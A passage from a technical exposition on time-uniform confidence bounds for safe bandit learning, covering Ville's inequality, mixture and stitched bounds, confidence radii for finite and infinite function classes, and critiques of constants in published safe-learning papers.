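The 2 inside the logarithm accounts for errors in both directions. The right-hand side is the half-width of the interval, the distance from its centre to either end. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $t = 10{,}000$, the half-width is 0.027. Replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/T$ with $T = 10{,}000$ raises it to 0.051.

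If the learner doesn't know $T$, it can spend its failure probability in ever smaller portions, such as

$$\delta_t = \frac{\delta}{t(t+1)} = \delta\Big(\frac1t - \frac1{t+1}\Big).$$

These add up to $\delta$ over infinitely many rounds, because neighbouring terms cancel. The half-width at $t = 10{,}000$ is then 0.066.

The union bound is wasteful here because it adds up the failure probabilities of 10,000 averages as if the averages were unrelated, even though the averages of 9,999 and 10,000 observations are almost equal.

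### Ville's inequality

A supermartingale is a sequence of random numbers $M_0, M_1, \dots$ whose expected next value, given the past, is never more than the current value:

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{t+1} \mid \text{past}] \le M_t.$$

An example is a gambler's wealth in a game with fair or unfavourable odds. It is non-negative if the gambler cannot go into debt. For a non-negative supermartingale with $M_0 = 1$, Ville's inequality is

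$$\mathbb{P}\big(M_t \ge 1/\delta \text{ for some } t\big) \le \delta.$$

A gambler who starts with 1 dollar therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 dollars, however long the game lasts.

To prove it, let the gambler stop at the first time $N$ when the wealth reaches $1/\delta$, and keep the money. The wealth under this plan, $M_{\min(n,N)}$, is still a supermartingale, because it doesn't change after stopping. Its expected value is therefore at most 1. It is at least $1/\delta$ if the gambler has stopped by time $n$, and at least 0 otherwise, so

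$$1 \ge \mathbb{E}\big[M_{\min(n,N)}\big] \ge \frac1\delta\,\mathbb{P}(N \le n).$$

Hence $\mathbb{P}(N \le n) \le \delta$ for every $n$. Since $\delta$ does not depend on $n$, letting $n$ grow shows that the same bound holds for an infinite run.

To apply this to noisy data, let $S_t$ be the sum of the first $t$ noise terms and pick a number $\lambda$. Define

$$M_t(\lambda) = \exp\big(\lambda S_t - \lambda^2 t/2\big).$$

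Each new observation multiplies $M_t(\lambda)$ by $\exp(\lambda \xi - \lambda^2/2)$, where $\xi$ is the new noise term. By the sub-Gaussian condition, this factor has mean at most 1 given the past. Ville's inequality with failure probability $\delta/2$, followed by taking logarithms, gives for $\lambda > 0$

$$S_t < \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda t}{2} \quad \text{for every } t, \text{ with probability at least } 1-\delta/2.$$

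Using $-\lambda$ gives the same bound in the other direction.

The argument only needs a condition on each noise term given the past, so the observations don't have to be independent. It also holds if we multiply each noise term by a number $z_s$ that is fixed before the noise is observed, with $\sum_s z_s^2$ replacing $t$. If $z_s$ is the difference between two candidate functions at the action $a_s$, this sum is the squared distance that the squared radius $\beta$ limits, so the bound on the noise leads to a bound on the set of functions.

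The bound is a straight line in $t$, and the choice of $\lambda$ determines where it is tight. With $\lambda = 0.0272$, the half-width for the average at $t = 10{,}000$ is 0.027, the same as in the single-round bound. But at $t = 100$ it is 1.37, which is useless for costs between 0 and 1. It also never falls below 0.0136, however much data there is.

### The mixture method

The gambler can avoid committing to one $\lambda$ by dividing the initial stake among many strategies. This amounts to averaging $M_t(\lambda)$ over a normal distribution for $\lambda$ with mean 0 and variance $1/\rho$. An average of supermartingales is a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality still applies. University of Washington's *Homework 2* (2022), an exercise sheet for a course on interactive learning, derives the result in these steps.

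Completing the square in the exponent gives the average in closed form:

$$\bar M_t = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{t+\rho}}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{S_t^2}{2(t+\rho)}\Big).$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this stays below $1/\delta$ forever. Solving for $S_t$,

$$|S_t| < \sqrt{(t+\rho)\,\log\frac{t+\rho}{\rho\,\delta^2}} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The mixture contains both positive and negative $\lambda$, so $\delta$ does not have to be split between the two directions. With $\rho = 1$, $t = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is about 15.2, so $|S_t|$ is below 390 and the half-width is 0.039.

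The learner must choose $\rho$ before seeing the data, and Howard and colleagues show how. For $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is tightest relative to $\sqrt t$ when $t$ is about $8.2\rho$. Targeting $t = 10{,}000$ therefore means setting $\rho \approx 1{,}218$, which reduces the half-width there to 0.030 but raises it at $t = 100$ from 0.33 to 0.89. Choosing a target that is too early loosens the bound much less than choosing one that is too late. If the learner runs 100 times longer than planned, the bound on $|S_t|/\sqrt t$ rises only from about 3.0 to 3.6.

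### Stitching

The mixture bound still contains $\log t$. Stitching reduces this to $\log\log t$ by applying Ville's inequality within blocks of time and taking a union bound over the blocks instead of over single rounds.

1. Divide time into blocks that double in length: round 1, rounds 2 to 3, rounds 4 to 7, and so on. Any growth factor above 1 works.
2. Give each block its own failure probability, so that the total is at most $\delta$. *Time-Uniform Confidence Spheres for Means of Random Vectors* (2023) gives block $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ the share $\delta/\big(1.645\,(k+1)^2\big)$, where 1.645 is the sum of $1/j^2$ over all positive integers $j$.
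3. Within each block, use the straight-line bound with a $\lambda$ suited to the middle of the block.
4. Add up the failure probabilities of the blocks.

Round 10,000 is in the 14th block, which gets a failure probability of about 0.00016, whereas the union bound over 10,000 rounds gives each round only 0.000005. Howard and colleagues use one line for the whole block and tune it to the geometric mean of the block's endpoints. With doubling blocks, this line is at most 1.5% above the best single-round bound with the same failure probability. The resulting half-width at $t = 10{,}000$ is about 0.044.

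The double logarithm appears because round $t$ is in a block numbered roughly $\log_2 t$. That block's failure probability shrinks like $1/(\log t)^2$, and the bound depends on the logarithm of this probability.

Howard and colleagues spend the failure probability a little more slowly, in proportion to $(k+1)^{-1.4}$, and obtain

$$|\bar X_t - \mu| \le 1.7\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(2t) + 0.72\log(10.4/\delta)}{t}} \quad \text{for every } t.$$

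At $t = 10{,}000$ this is 0.042. No bound that holds for all $t$ can shrink at a faster rate in the long run, again by the law of the iterated logarithm. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) points out that no schedule for setting each block's failure probability is best everywhere, and that halving it with each block soon produces intervals with essentially 100% confidence, which are wider than necessary.

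### What each method costs

The table gives half-widths for 1-sub-Gaussian data with $\delta = 0.05$, and its last column gives the corresponding squared radii $\beta$. With one action and constant candidate functions, the squared distance between a candidate and the fitted average is $t$ times their squared difference, so $\beta$ is $t$ times the squared half-width.

| Bound | $t=100$ | $t=10{,}000$ | $t=1{,}000{,}000$ | $\beta$ at $t=10{,}000$ |
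|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round only | 0.27 | 0.027 | 0.0027 | 7.4 |
| Union, $T = 10{,}000$ | 0.51 | 0.051 | not covered | 25.8 |
| Union, $\delta/(t(t+1))$ | 0.51 | 0.066 | 0.0079 | 44.2 |
| Line tuned to 10,000 | 1.37 | 0.027 | 0.0137 | 7.4 |
| Mixture, $\rho = 1$ | 0.33 | 0.039 | 0.0045 | 15.2 |
| Mixture, $\rho = 1{,}218$ | 0.89 | 0.030 | 0.0036 | 9.2 |
| Stitched (Howard and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.042 | 0.0043 | 17.7 |

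The squared radius matters because a safe learner's waiting time can be proportional to it. In the dosing example, a squared radius of 25.8 instead of 15.2 would mean waiting about 70% longer before giving the high dose.

Stitching has the best growth rate, but it takes about 300,000 rounds to beat the mixture with $\rho = 1$ and about 1.5 billion to beat the tuned mixture. Howard and colleagues recommend their stitched bound only where a simple closed formula is essential, and they consider mixtures a good compromise in practice.

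All of these bounds use a known noise scale, which can be far too cautious for rare costs. Suppose 1% of users opt out after a notification. The general noise scale for observations of 0 or 1 is 0.5, but the standard deviation here is only about 0.1. Howard and colleagues give another uniform bound that adapts to the observed variance. After 10,000 observations, its half-width would be about 0.006, compared with about 0.019 for a mixture with scale 0.5 and $\rho = 1$. Putting the estimated variance into the mixture formula is not safe. When Howard and colleagues tried this on data with a 1% success rate, the intervals were too narrow and missed the true mean too often.

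### Fixed horizons and random stopping times

A fixed-horizon guarantee covers rounds 1 to $T$, with $T$ chosen in advance. This is enough if the learner is certain to stop by round $T$. If it continues to round $2T$ with the failure probability still set at $\delta/T$ per round, the union bound guarantees only that the total failure probability is at most $2\delta$. The mixture and stitched bounds cover every round without a horizon chosen in advance.

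A guarantee may also cover only the rounds from some $m$ onwards. This is not enough by itself when the constraint applies from the first round, but the learner can play its known safe action until round $m$.

The end date becomes a problem when the data determine when the learner stops. This happens in pure exploration, where the learner tries actions to recommend a policy at the end, and the reward it collects along the way doesn't count. *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2023) divides such an algorithm into rules for choosing the next action, stopping and making the recommendation.

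*Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints* (Das and Basu, 2024) studies this problem when the learner must also estimate the constraints. The learner looks for a policy that satisfies them and whose reward is within a tolerance $r$ of the best such policy. After every round, it considers the alternative mean rewards under which its current recommendation would fall short by more than $r$. It stops once the mismatch between the data and the best-fitting alternative exceeds a threshold.

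The learner cannot know in advance when it will stop, so no fixed $T$ is sure to cover the stopping time. A single-round bound also gives no guarantee when the learner checks it repeatedly. Suppose an action's mean cost is slightly above the limit, and the learner stops as soon as a single-round 95% interval lies entirely below the limit. In any given round, the chance of this mistake is at most about 2.5%. But the chance that the learner ever makes it approaches 100% as the excess cost approaches zero. With a 95% interval that is uniform over all $t$, the chance of ever making it is at most 5%.

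Das and Basu's threshold accordingly contains a term proportional to $\log(1+\log N_a)$, where $N_a$ is the number of times the learner has played action $a$. Their lemma on confidence sets begins "At any time $t$" and states the probability only after that, so it reads as if the guarantee applies to each round separately. A learner that chooses when to use the set needs the guarantee to hold in every round at once.

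One of their two algorithms, LAGEX, has an expected stopping time that matches the known-constraint lower bound to leading order as $\delta$ approaches zero. In that limit, $\log(1/\delta)$ dominates the double logarithm, so making the guarantee hold in every round adds relatively little to the threshold. It adds much more at ordinary confidence levels. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\log(1/\delta)$ is 3.0, while $\log(1+\log N_a)$ is already 2.3 after 10,000 plays, and the threshold multiplies this double logarithm by at least 3 when it counts at least one action.

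The tolerance $r$ is included because the exact best policy can be very sensitive to errors in the constraints. In one of Das and Basu's examples, changing a constraint by 0.005 moves the best policy and sharply increases the number of samples needed. *Safely Optimal* (Das, Azize and Basu, 2026) also shows that identifying the exact best safe policy is statistically unstable. Its method, PRUNE, searches for a safe policy close to the best and uses two new stopping rules.

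These guarantees apply only to the recommendation. Das and Basu's learner explores with a permissive set of policies, so it can exceed the limits before it stops.

### Dividing the failure probability

A safe learner has at least two confidence sets, one for reward and one for cost. If each holds in every round at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, the union bound guarantees only probability $1-2\delta$ that both do. Pacchiano and colleagues do not account for this in their linear analysis, where they state $1-\delta$ both for each set and for the joint event. For nonlinear functions, they allow each set a failure probability of $\delta/2$.

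With one reward and $m$ costs, the learner can give each set a failure probability of $\delta/(m+1)$. The union bound doesn't require independence, so it holds even if reward and cost are correlated, as they are in the problems that Das and colleagues study. The sets grow only slightly because the squared radius depends on the logarithm of the failure probability. In the mixture bound with $\rho = 1$ and $t = 10{,}000$, going from one set to six raises the squared radius from 15.2 to 18.8.

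Das and Basu put all the constraints into one confidence set with a common radius. Their formula contains $\log(K/\delta)$, where $K$ is the number of actions. A plain union bound over $d$ constraints would give $\log(d/\delta)$ instead.

The failure probability doesn't have to be split equally. The learner can give a cost set a smaller share because a miss there may break the limit, while a miss in the reward set may lose reward. With a total failure probability of 0.05, the learner could use 0.04 for reward and 0.01 for cost. The chance of a violation is then at most 1%, compared with 2.5% under an equal split, and the squared radius of the cost set in the same example grows by only about 11%.

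### A theorem with everything stated

Pacchiano and colleagues' bound for finite classes can serve as a model, stated here for $m$ costs and an arbitrary division of $\delta$. The true reward function is $f_0^*$, and the true cost functions are $f_1^*, \dots, f_m^*$.

Suppose each $f_i^*$ belongs to a known finite class $F_i$, and all functions and observations take values in $[0,1]$. In each round, the learner chooses $a_t$ using only the available actions, earlier observations and its own random draws. Given the past and $a_t$, each observation has mean $f_i^*(a_t)$. Before round 1, the learner fixes positive numbers $\delta_0, \dots, \delta_m$ with sum at most $\delta$, and sets the squared radii to
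$$\beta_{i,t} = 512\,\log\frac{12\,|F_i|\,\log(2t)}{\delta_i}.$$
The confidence set $F_{i,t}$ contains the functions in $F_i$ whose total squared difference from the least-squares fit, over rounds 1 to $t-1$, is at most $\beta_{i,t}$. Then there is one event $E$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the observations and the learner's random draws, on which
$$f_i^* \in F_{i,t} \quad\text{for every } i = 0,\dots,m \text{ and every } t \ge 1.$$
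On $E$, if every $a_t$ is in the intersection of the $m$ cautious sets, then $f_i^*(a_t) \le \tau_i$ for every $i = 1,\dots,m$ and every $t \ge 1$.

The factor $|F_i|$ comes from a further union bound over the candidate functions. The time index appears only as $\log(2t)$ inside another logarithm because the proof uses a stitched bound.

The true functions must also stay the same from round to round. Howard and colleagues warn that a learner which intersects all its past confidence sets can end up with an empty set, especially if the quantity being estimated drifts over time. Read literally, the requirement to stay within the limit under every function in the set would then make every action count as safe, because the set contains no functions. The learner should instead return to the known safe action, provided the drift has not made that unsafe too.

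## How the number of hypotheses sets the radius

For one confidence set with failure probability $\delta$, the theorem above uses the squared radius $512\log(12|F|\log(2t)/\delta)$. A more direct proof under the same assumptions gives $2\log(|F|/\delta)$. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, the second squared radius is about 380 times smaller. A safe learner's waiting time can shrink by a similar factor.

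### The radius for a finite class

Let $F$ be a finite class that contains the true function $f^*$, and let $y_s = f^*(a_s) + \xi_s$ be the reward or cost observed in round $s$. The noise is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$ (written $R$ in the first section). For each function $f$, define

$$D_t(f) = \sum_{s<t}\big(f(a_s)-f^*(a_s)\big)^2, \qquad Z_t(f) = \sum_{s<t}\xi_s\big(f(a_s)-f^*(a_s)\big).$$

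$D_t(f)$ is the squared distance from $f$ to the truth $f^*$ on past data. $Z_t(f)$ measures how much the noise favoured $f$. The confidence set contains $f^*$ exactly when its centre $\hat f_t$ satisfies $D_t(\hat f_t) \le \beta$, so we need a bound on $D_t(\hat f_t)$ that holds in every round.

**Least squares.** Let $L_t(f)$ be the total squared error of $f$. Substituting $y_s = f^*(a_s)+\xi_s$ and expanding the squares gives

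$$L_t(f) - L_t(f^*) = D_t(f) - 2Z_t(f).$$

The fit $\hat f_t$ has the smallest squared error in the class, so the left side is at most zero when $f = \hat f_t$. Therefore

$$D_t(\hat f_t) \le 2Z_t(\hat f_t).$$

This is usually called the basic inequality. It means the fit can be far from the truth only if the noise correlates strongly with the difference between them.

**Noise for one function.** Now fix a function $f$ before seeing any data. The difference $f(a_s)-f^*(a_s)$ is then known before the noise $\xi_s$ arrives, so $\exp\big(\lambda Z_t(f) - \lambda^2\sigma^2D_t(f)/2\big)$ is a supermartingale. Ville's inequality, with $\lambda = 1/(2\sigma^2)$ and failure probability $\delta'$, gives

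$$2Z_t(f) \le 4\sigma^2\log\frac{1}{\delta'} + \frac{D_t(f)}{2}\quad\text{for every } t.$$

**All functions at once.** We can't apply this bound directly to $\hat f_t$, because least squares picks $\hat f_t$ after seeing the noise. Instead, we give every function in $F$ a failure probability of $\delta/|F|$. By the union bound, all the inequalities hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the one for $\hat f_t$ holds whichever function that turns out to be. Combining it with the basic inequality,

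$$D_t(\hat f_t) \le 4\sigma^2\log\frac{|F|}{\delta} + \frac{D_t(\hat f_t)}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = 8\sigma^2\log\frac{|F|}{\delta}.$$

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* uses the same argument with the same $\lambda$. Any other $\lambda$ makes $\frac{2\log(|F|/\delta)}{\lambda(1-\lambda\sigma^2)}$ larger, so 8 is the smallest constant this proof can give.

The bound no longer depends on the round number $t$. In the previous section, a bound with a single $\lambda$ was tight around one sample size and loose elsewhere. Here the loose part is $D_t(f)/2$, which we can subtract from the left side. The typical size of $Z_t(f)$ grows roughly like $\sqrt{D_t(f)}$, but a wrong function fits the data better than the true one only if $Z_t(f)$ reaches $D_t(f)/2$. This almost never happens when $D_t(f)$ is large.

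When observations lie between 0 and 1, we can take $\sigma = 1/2$, which gives $\beta = 2\log(|F|/\delta)$. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is 8.2 for three hypotheses, 19.8 for a thousand and 33.6 for a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of hypotheses adds 4.6 to $\beta$, as does each tenfold reduction in $\delta$.

The argument also works when a function returns a vector, such as the mean next state in a Markov decision process. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* replaces squared differences with squared lengths and requires the noise to be sub-Gaussian in every direction. For a finite class, the number of coordinates doesn't appear in the formula.

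Some classes need a radius proportional to $\log|F|$. Suppose there are $K$ unrelated actions, each with a cost of either $c$ or $c+h$, so that $|F| = 2^K$. All the true costs are $c$, the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the learner plays each action $n$ times. If $h = 2.4\sigma/\sqrt n$, the fit gets each action wrong with probability 11.5%, and each mistake adds $nh^2 = 5.76\sigma^2$ to the squared distance between the fit and the truth. The expected total is $0.66\sigma^2K$, or about $0.96\sigma^2\log|F|$. For large $K$ the total is usually close to its expected value, so a much smaller radius would usually exclude the true costs. The constant 8 is therefore at most about eight times too large for such classes.

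### Where the published 512 comes from

Pacchiano and colleagues start from the same basic inequality. Their observations lie between 0 and 1, so the direct proof applies to their problem without changes. But they bound the noise with a version of Freedman's inequality, which depends on the variance of the terms in the sum. Let

$$\Lambda = \log\frac{24|F|\log(2t)}{\delta}.$$

The 24 is twice the 12 in the theorem above because the reward and cost sets each get half of $\delta$. Their inequality gives, for every function and every round,

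$$Z_t(f) \le 4\sqrt{D_t(f)\,\Lambda} + 6\Lambda.$$

This inequality is based on the stitched bound of Howard and colleagues, which is where the $\log\log t$ inside $\Lambda$ comes from. The blocks here divide up accumulated variance instead of rounds. Each round adds at most 1 to the variance, so after $t$ rounds the block number is at most about $\log_2 t$.

To isolate $D_t$, the proof replaces the square root with a sum, using $2\sqrt{xy}\le x+y$. Done tightly, this gives

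$$4\sqrt{D_t(f)\,\Lambda} \le \frac{D_t(f)}{4} + 16\Lambda.$$

The paper uses 64 where 16 would be enough. It then rounds $64+6 = 70$ up to 128, because it writes the result as $64B(B+1)$ for a general bound $B$ on the values and sets $B=1$ at the end. Substituting this into the basic inequality gives $D_t(\hat f_t)\le D_t(\hat f_t)/2 + 256\Lambda$, so $D_t(\hat f_t)\le 512\Lambda$. With 16 in place of 64 and no rounding, the same steps reduce the constant from 512 to $4(16+6) = 88$.

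The proof bounds the noise variance by 1, but an observation between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4. Using 1/4 instead, and solving the resulting quadratic inequality exactly, reduces the constant further, to 36.

The table shows the effect of each change for $|F| = 1{,}000$, $t = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, with $\delta$ shared between the reward and cost sets.

| Squared radius | What changes | Value |
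|---|---|---|
| $512\Lambda$ | As published | 7,872 |
| $280\Lambda$ | No rounding of 70 to 128 | 4,305 |
| $88\Lambda$ | 16 instead of 64 | 1,353 |
| $36\Lambda$ | Variance at most 1/4 | 553 |
| $2\log(2\lvert F\rvert/\delta)$ | Direct proof with one $\lambda$ | 21 |

If a single set gets all of $\delta$, the last value is 19.8.

A variance-based bound is useful when the noise is usually small, as with the rare opt-outs in the previous section. This proof loses that advantage by replacing the variance with a fixed upper limit. It also starts from a bound that is fairly tight at every scale and then replaces it with a straight line. A single $\lambda$ would have given a straight line without the double logarithm.

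The double logarithm accounts for about 1,170 of the 7,872, and going from 10,000 to a million rounds raises the published radius by only about 2.5%. Most of the excess comes from the constant.

After 10,000 rounds, a function in a set with squared radius 19.8 can differ from the centre by at most 0.04 in root mean square over the actions played. With a squared radius of 7,872, the limit is 0.89, which excludes almost nothing when all values lie between 0 and 1. The squared distance between two such functions grows by at most 1 per round, so the published set contains the entire class for about the first 7,860 rounds, whatever the data.

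In the four-action example, each play of the safe action adds 0.01 to the squared distance between $f_3$ and the other two hypotheses. If the centre is one of those two, the direct radius of 8.19 rules out $f_3$ after 819 plays, while the published radius takes about 507,000. Even after only 819 plays, $f_3$ has just a 0.2% chance, approximately, of fitting better than the truth if the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.5. The formula doesn't support the value $\beta = 2$ used earlier for illustration, because it would need $\delta$ above 1 to produce it.

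The paper contains three further slips, none of which undermines safety:

- The radius formula already divides $\delta$ between the two sets, but the definition of the sets halves it again. This adds $512\log 2 \approx 355$ to each squared radius.
- The definition uses the unsquared distance discussed in the first section. A learner that followed it literally, with 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta = 0.05$, would keep the entire class for about 73 million rounds.
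- The statement of the Freedman-type lemma uses the squares of the observed terms, but its proof establishes the bound only for their conditional variances. The proof of the radius uses the variance version, so the radius is unaffected.

### Infinite classes and covering numbers

The union bound over functions fails for an infinite class because $\log|F|$ is infinite. If the functions can be listed, the learner can give the $k$-th one a failure probability of $\delta/(k(k+1))$. The squared radius is then $8\sigma^2\log(k(k+1)/\delta)$, where $k$ is the current fit's position in the list. The horizon doesn't appear in this formula. But most infinite classes in use, such as the class of all linear functions, are too large to list.

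The usual way to handle an infinite class $F$ is to use a cover, a finite set of functions such that every function in $F$ is within $\alpha$ of one of them at every action. The covering number $N(F,\alpha)$ is the size of the smallest such set. For example, if $F$ consists of all constant functions with values between 0 and 1, the 50 constants 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99 form a cover with $\alpha = 0.01$. A class with $d$ bounded parameters that affect its values smoothly has a covering number of order $(1/\alpha)^d$, so the logarithm of the covering number grows like $d\log(1/\alpha)$.

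*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* gives the squared radius

$$\beta_t = 8\sigma^2\log\frac{N(F,\alpha)}{\delta} + 2\alpha t\Big(8C + \sqrt{8\sigma^2\log(4t^2/\delta)}\Big),$$

where $C$ bounds the size of the functions' values. The true function is in the confidence set in every round with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

The first term is the finite-class radius applied to the cover. The second is the discretisation error, which arises because the least-squares fit is usually not in the cover. Replacing the fit with a cover function within $\alpha$ of it changes the squared error and the squared distance in every round by amounts proportional to $\alpha$, and these changes add up over $t$ rounds. The square root bounds the largest noise term so far, and this bound requires the second $\delta$.

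Choosing $\alpha$ involves a trade-off, shown below for unrelated actions whose mean costs can be anything between 0 and 1. The example uses $t = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 1/2$, $C = 1$ and $\delta = 0.025$, so the total failure probability is 0.05.

| $\alpha$ | Discretisation error | $\beta$, one action | $\beta$, ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,971 | 2,986 | 3,057 |
| $1/t$ | 30 | 54 | 207 |
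| $1/(10t)$ | 3 | 32 | 227 |
| $1/t^2$ | 0.003 | 43 | 362 |

A fixed $\alpha$ eventually fails because the discretisation error grows in proportion to $t$. Setting $\alpha = 1/t$ reduces that growth to a slowly increasing logarithm. The learner needs to fix the cover for the whole run, so papers set $\alpha$ to $1/T$ or a power of it, where $T$ is the horizon. The covering number then depends on $T$, which adds a term of about $8\sigma^2d\log T$ to the squared radius. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* uses $1/T^2$, which makes the discretisation error negligible but doubles the logarithm.

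If the observations lie between 0 and 1, as in the safe-learning problem of Pacchiano and colleagues, the discretisation error can be much smaller. Moving a function by $\alpha$ changes each squared error by at most $2\alpha$ and each squared distance by at most $2\alpha$. The proof then gives

$$\beta_t = 8\sigma^2\log\frac{N(F,\alpha)}{\delta} + 6\alpha t$$

with failure probability $\delta$ instead of $2\delta$. For one action and $\alpha = 1/t$, this is 29 instead of 54.

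This bound is still far from tight. The mixture bound from the previous section, rescaled to $\sigma = 1/2$, gives a squared radius of only 3.8 for the same one-action problem. A union bound over a fine cover counts thousands of nearly identical constants as separate hypotheses, just as a union bound over rounds treats nearly identical averages as unrelated.

### How the horizon enters

| Source of $T$ or $t$ | Effect on the squared radius | Avoidable? |
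|---|---|---|
| Union bound over rounds | Adds $8\sigma^2\log T$ | Yes |
| Stitching | Adds a multiple of $\log\log t$ | Yes for finite classes, no for a continuum of constants |
| Cover with $\alpha = 1/T$ | Adds about $8\sigma^2d\log T$ for $d$ parameters | Partly |
| Bound on the largest noise term | Multiplies part of the discretisation error by about $\sqrt{\log t}$ | Yes, with bounded observations |
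| Several values of $\alpha$ tried at once | Adds a multiple of $\log\log T$ | Yes |
| Guarantee for every window of rounds | Adds a multiple of $\log T$ | Yes, unless the algorithm needs such windows |
| $\delta$ set to a multiple of $1/T$ | Adds $8\sigma^2\log T$ | Yes, if $\delta$ can be fixed |
| Very rich class | Grows like a power of $T$ | No, though proofs may exaggerate the power |
| True function outside the class by $\varepsilon$ | Adds a multiple of $\varepsilon^2T$ | No |

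Two papers have $\log t$ in the radius even though the class is finite. *Second Order Bounds for Contextual Bandits with Function Approximation* (2024) uses a multiple of $\log(t|F|/\delta)$, and *Experiment Planning with Function Approximation* (2024) uses $\log(2t|F|/\delta)$ for its squared radius. When the noise is sub-Gaussian with a known scale, the direct proof shows that the $t$ is unnecessary in both. With the constant kept at $8\sigma^2$, including $t$ in the first expression would raise the squared radius from 19.8 to 38.2 in the 1,000-hypothesis example.

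For the class of all constants, the radius must grow if the set is centred on the least-squares fit. The fit is the average of the observations, and its squared distance from the truth, summed over the observations, is the squared sum of the noise divided by the number of observations. For independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the law of the iterated logarithm says that the ratio of this quantity to $2\sigma^2\log\log t$ comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. A set whose radius stays below this level by a fixed proportion will therefore eventually exclude the truth. A finite class avoids the problem because the fit must be one of its functions, so once the average is close enough to the truth, the fit is exactly right.

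**Choosing the cover and the window.** *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (2018) doesn't fix the accuracy of its cover in advance. Its corresponding bound is the smallest value, over all $\varepsilon$, of

$$50\varepsilon T + 160\log\frac{4N_\varepsilon\log T}{\delta},$$

where $N_\varepsilon$ is the expected size of a cover of accuracy $\varepsilon$ on the contexts that occur. The paper needs to consider only values of $\varepsilon$ between $1/T$ and 1. At $\varepsilon = 1/T$ the first term is only 50, so a finer cover could save no more than that. The $\log T$ inside the logarithm is there because the proof applies a union bound to about $\log T$ values of $\varepsilon$. Fixing $\varepsilon$ beforehand would remove it.

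The paper then takes another union bound over every possible first and last round. For $T = 10{,}000$ there are about 50 million such windows. Splitting $\delta$ equally among them adds 17.7 to the logarithm, or about 2,800 after multiplying by 160. A learner that always uses all its past data does not need this union bound.

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* bounds expected regret and sets the failure probability to $\delta = 1/(8T)$, so that the expected loss from misses doesn't grow with the horizon $T$. For 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, the finite-class radius is then 36.4. This $\delta$ is smaller than necessary, even for bounding expected regret. With $\delta = 1/\sqrt T$, the radius is 23.0 and the expected loss from misses is of order $\sqrt T$, which is no worse than the usual regret. In a safe problem, the acceptable risk of a violation determines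 $\delta$, and that risk need not depend on $T$.

**Rich classes.** Suppose actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the class contains every cost function whose values at any two actions differ by at most the distance between them. We can build a cover by moving along the line in steps of length $\alpha$ and letting the function rise by $\alpha$, fall by $\alpha$ or stay level at each step. There are about $3^{1/\alpha}$ such paths, so the logarithm of the covering number grows like $1/\alpha$. Balancing this against $6\alpha T$ gives a squared radius of order $\sqrt T$.

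Some of that growth is unavoidable. If the true function is flat and the learner divides its plays equally among $K$ evenly spaced actions, the fit can match all $K$ averages as long as the errors in neighbouring averages differ by less than $1/K$. The squared distance from the truth is then about $K\sigma^2$. The errors are small enough for $K$ up to a small multiple of $T^{1/3}$, so the squared radius must grow at least as fast as $T^{1/3}$. Better proofs could at most reduce the power of $T$ from 1/2 to 1/3.

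**A true function outside the class.** *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (2021) allows the true function to differ by up to $\varepsilon$ from its best approximation in the class. For a finite class and one action per round, its inequality leads to a squared radius of

$$32\varepsilon^2T + 32\sigma^2\log\frac{|F|}{\delta}.$$

Over 10,000 rounds, the first term is 32 if $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 3,200 if $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

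Some of this growth is unavoidable. Suppose the class contains only the constant costs 0.30 and 0.32, and the true cost is just under 0.31. The better approximation is 0.30, but for any given horizon the true cost can be so close to the midpoint that the fit is 0.32 almost half the time. The two candidates differ by $2\varepsilon = 0.02$, so the squared distance between them grows by $4\varepsilon^2$ per round and reaches 4 after 10,000 rounds. A radius that didn't grow with the horizon would eventually exclude the better candidate in almost half of all runs.

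Enlarging the set also doesn't fully restore safety. It ensures only that the set contains the best approximation, and an action whose constraint value is at most $\tau$ under that approximation may have a true value of $\tau+\varepsilon$. A learner that knows $\varepsilon$ can restore safety by lowering its limit to $\tau-\varepsilon$, provided the safe action still satisfies that limit.

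## The radius in linear models

For a class with $d$ parameters, a cover adds about $8\sigma^2d\log T$ to the squared radius. For linear functions, a proof without a cover reduces this term to about $R^2d\log T$, where $R$, like $\sigma$, is the noise scale. With five parameters, a noise scale of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the term is about 11.5 instead of 92.

In a linear model, every action has a known feature vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. Its mean reward is the inner product $\langle x,\theta^*\rangle$ with an unknown vector $\theta^*$, and its mean cost is $\langle x,\mu^*\rangle$ with another unknown vector $\mu^*$. Each candidate function is therefore given by a vector, and the confidence set is a region of $d$-dimensional space. The derivation below uses $\theta^*$ and also applies to $\mu^*$.

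### Regularised least squares and the ellipsoid

After $t$ observations $y_1,\dots,y_t$, the learner picks the vector $\hat\theta_t$ that minimises

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big(y_s-\langle x_s,\theta\rangle\big)^2+\lambda\|\theta\|^2.$$

The penalty $\lambda>0$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ of the supermartingales above) makes the answer unique even if the learner has not yet tried every direction. The solution is

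$$\hat\theta_t=V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t}y_sx_s,\qquad V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t}x_sx_s^\top.$$

The matrix $V_t$ records how much the learner has explored each direction. If it has played the first unit vector $n$ times and nothing else, the first diagonal entry of $V_t$ is $\lambda+n$ and the others are $\lambda$. The confidence set is the ellipsoid

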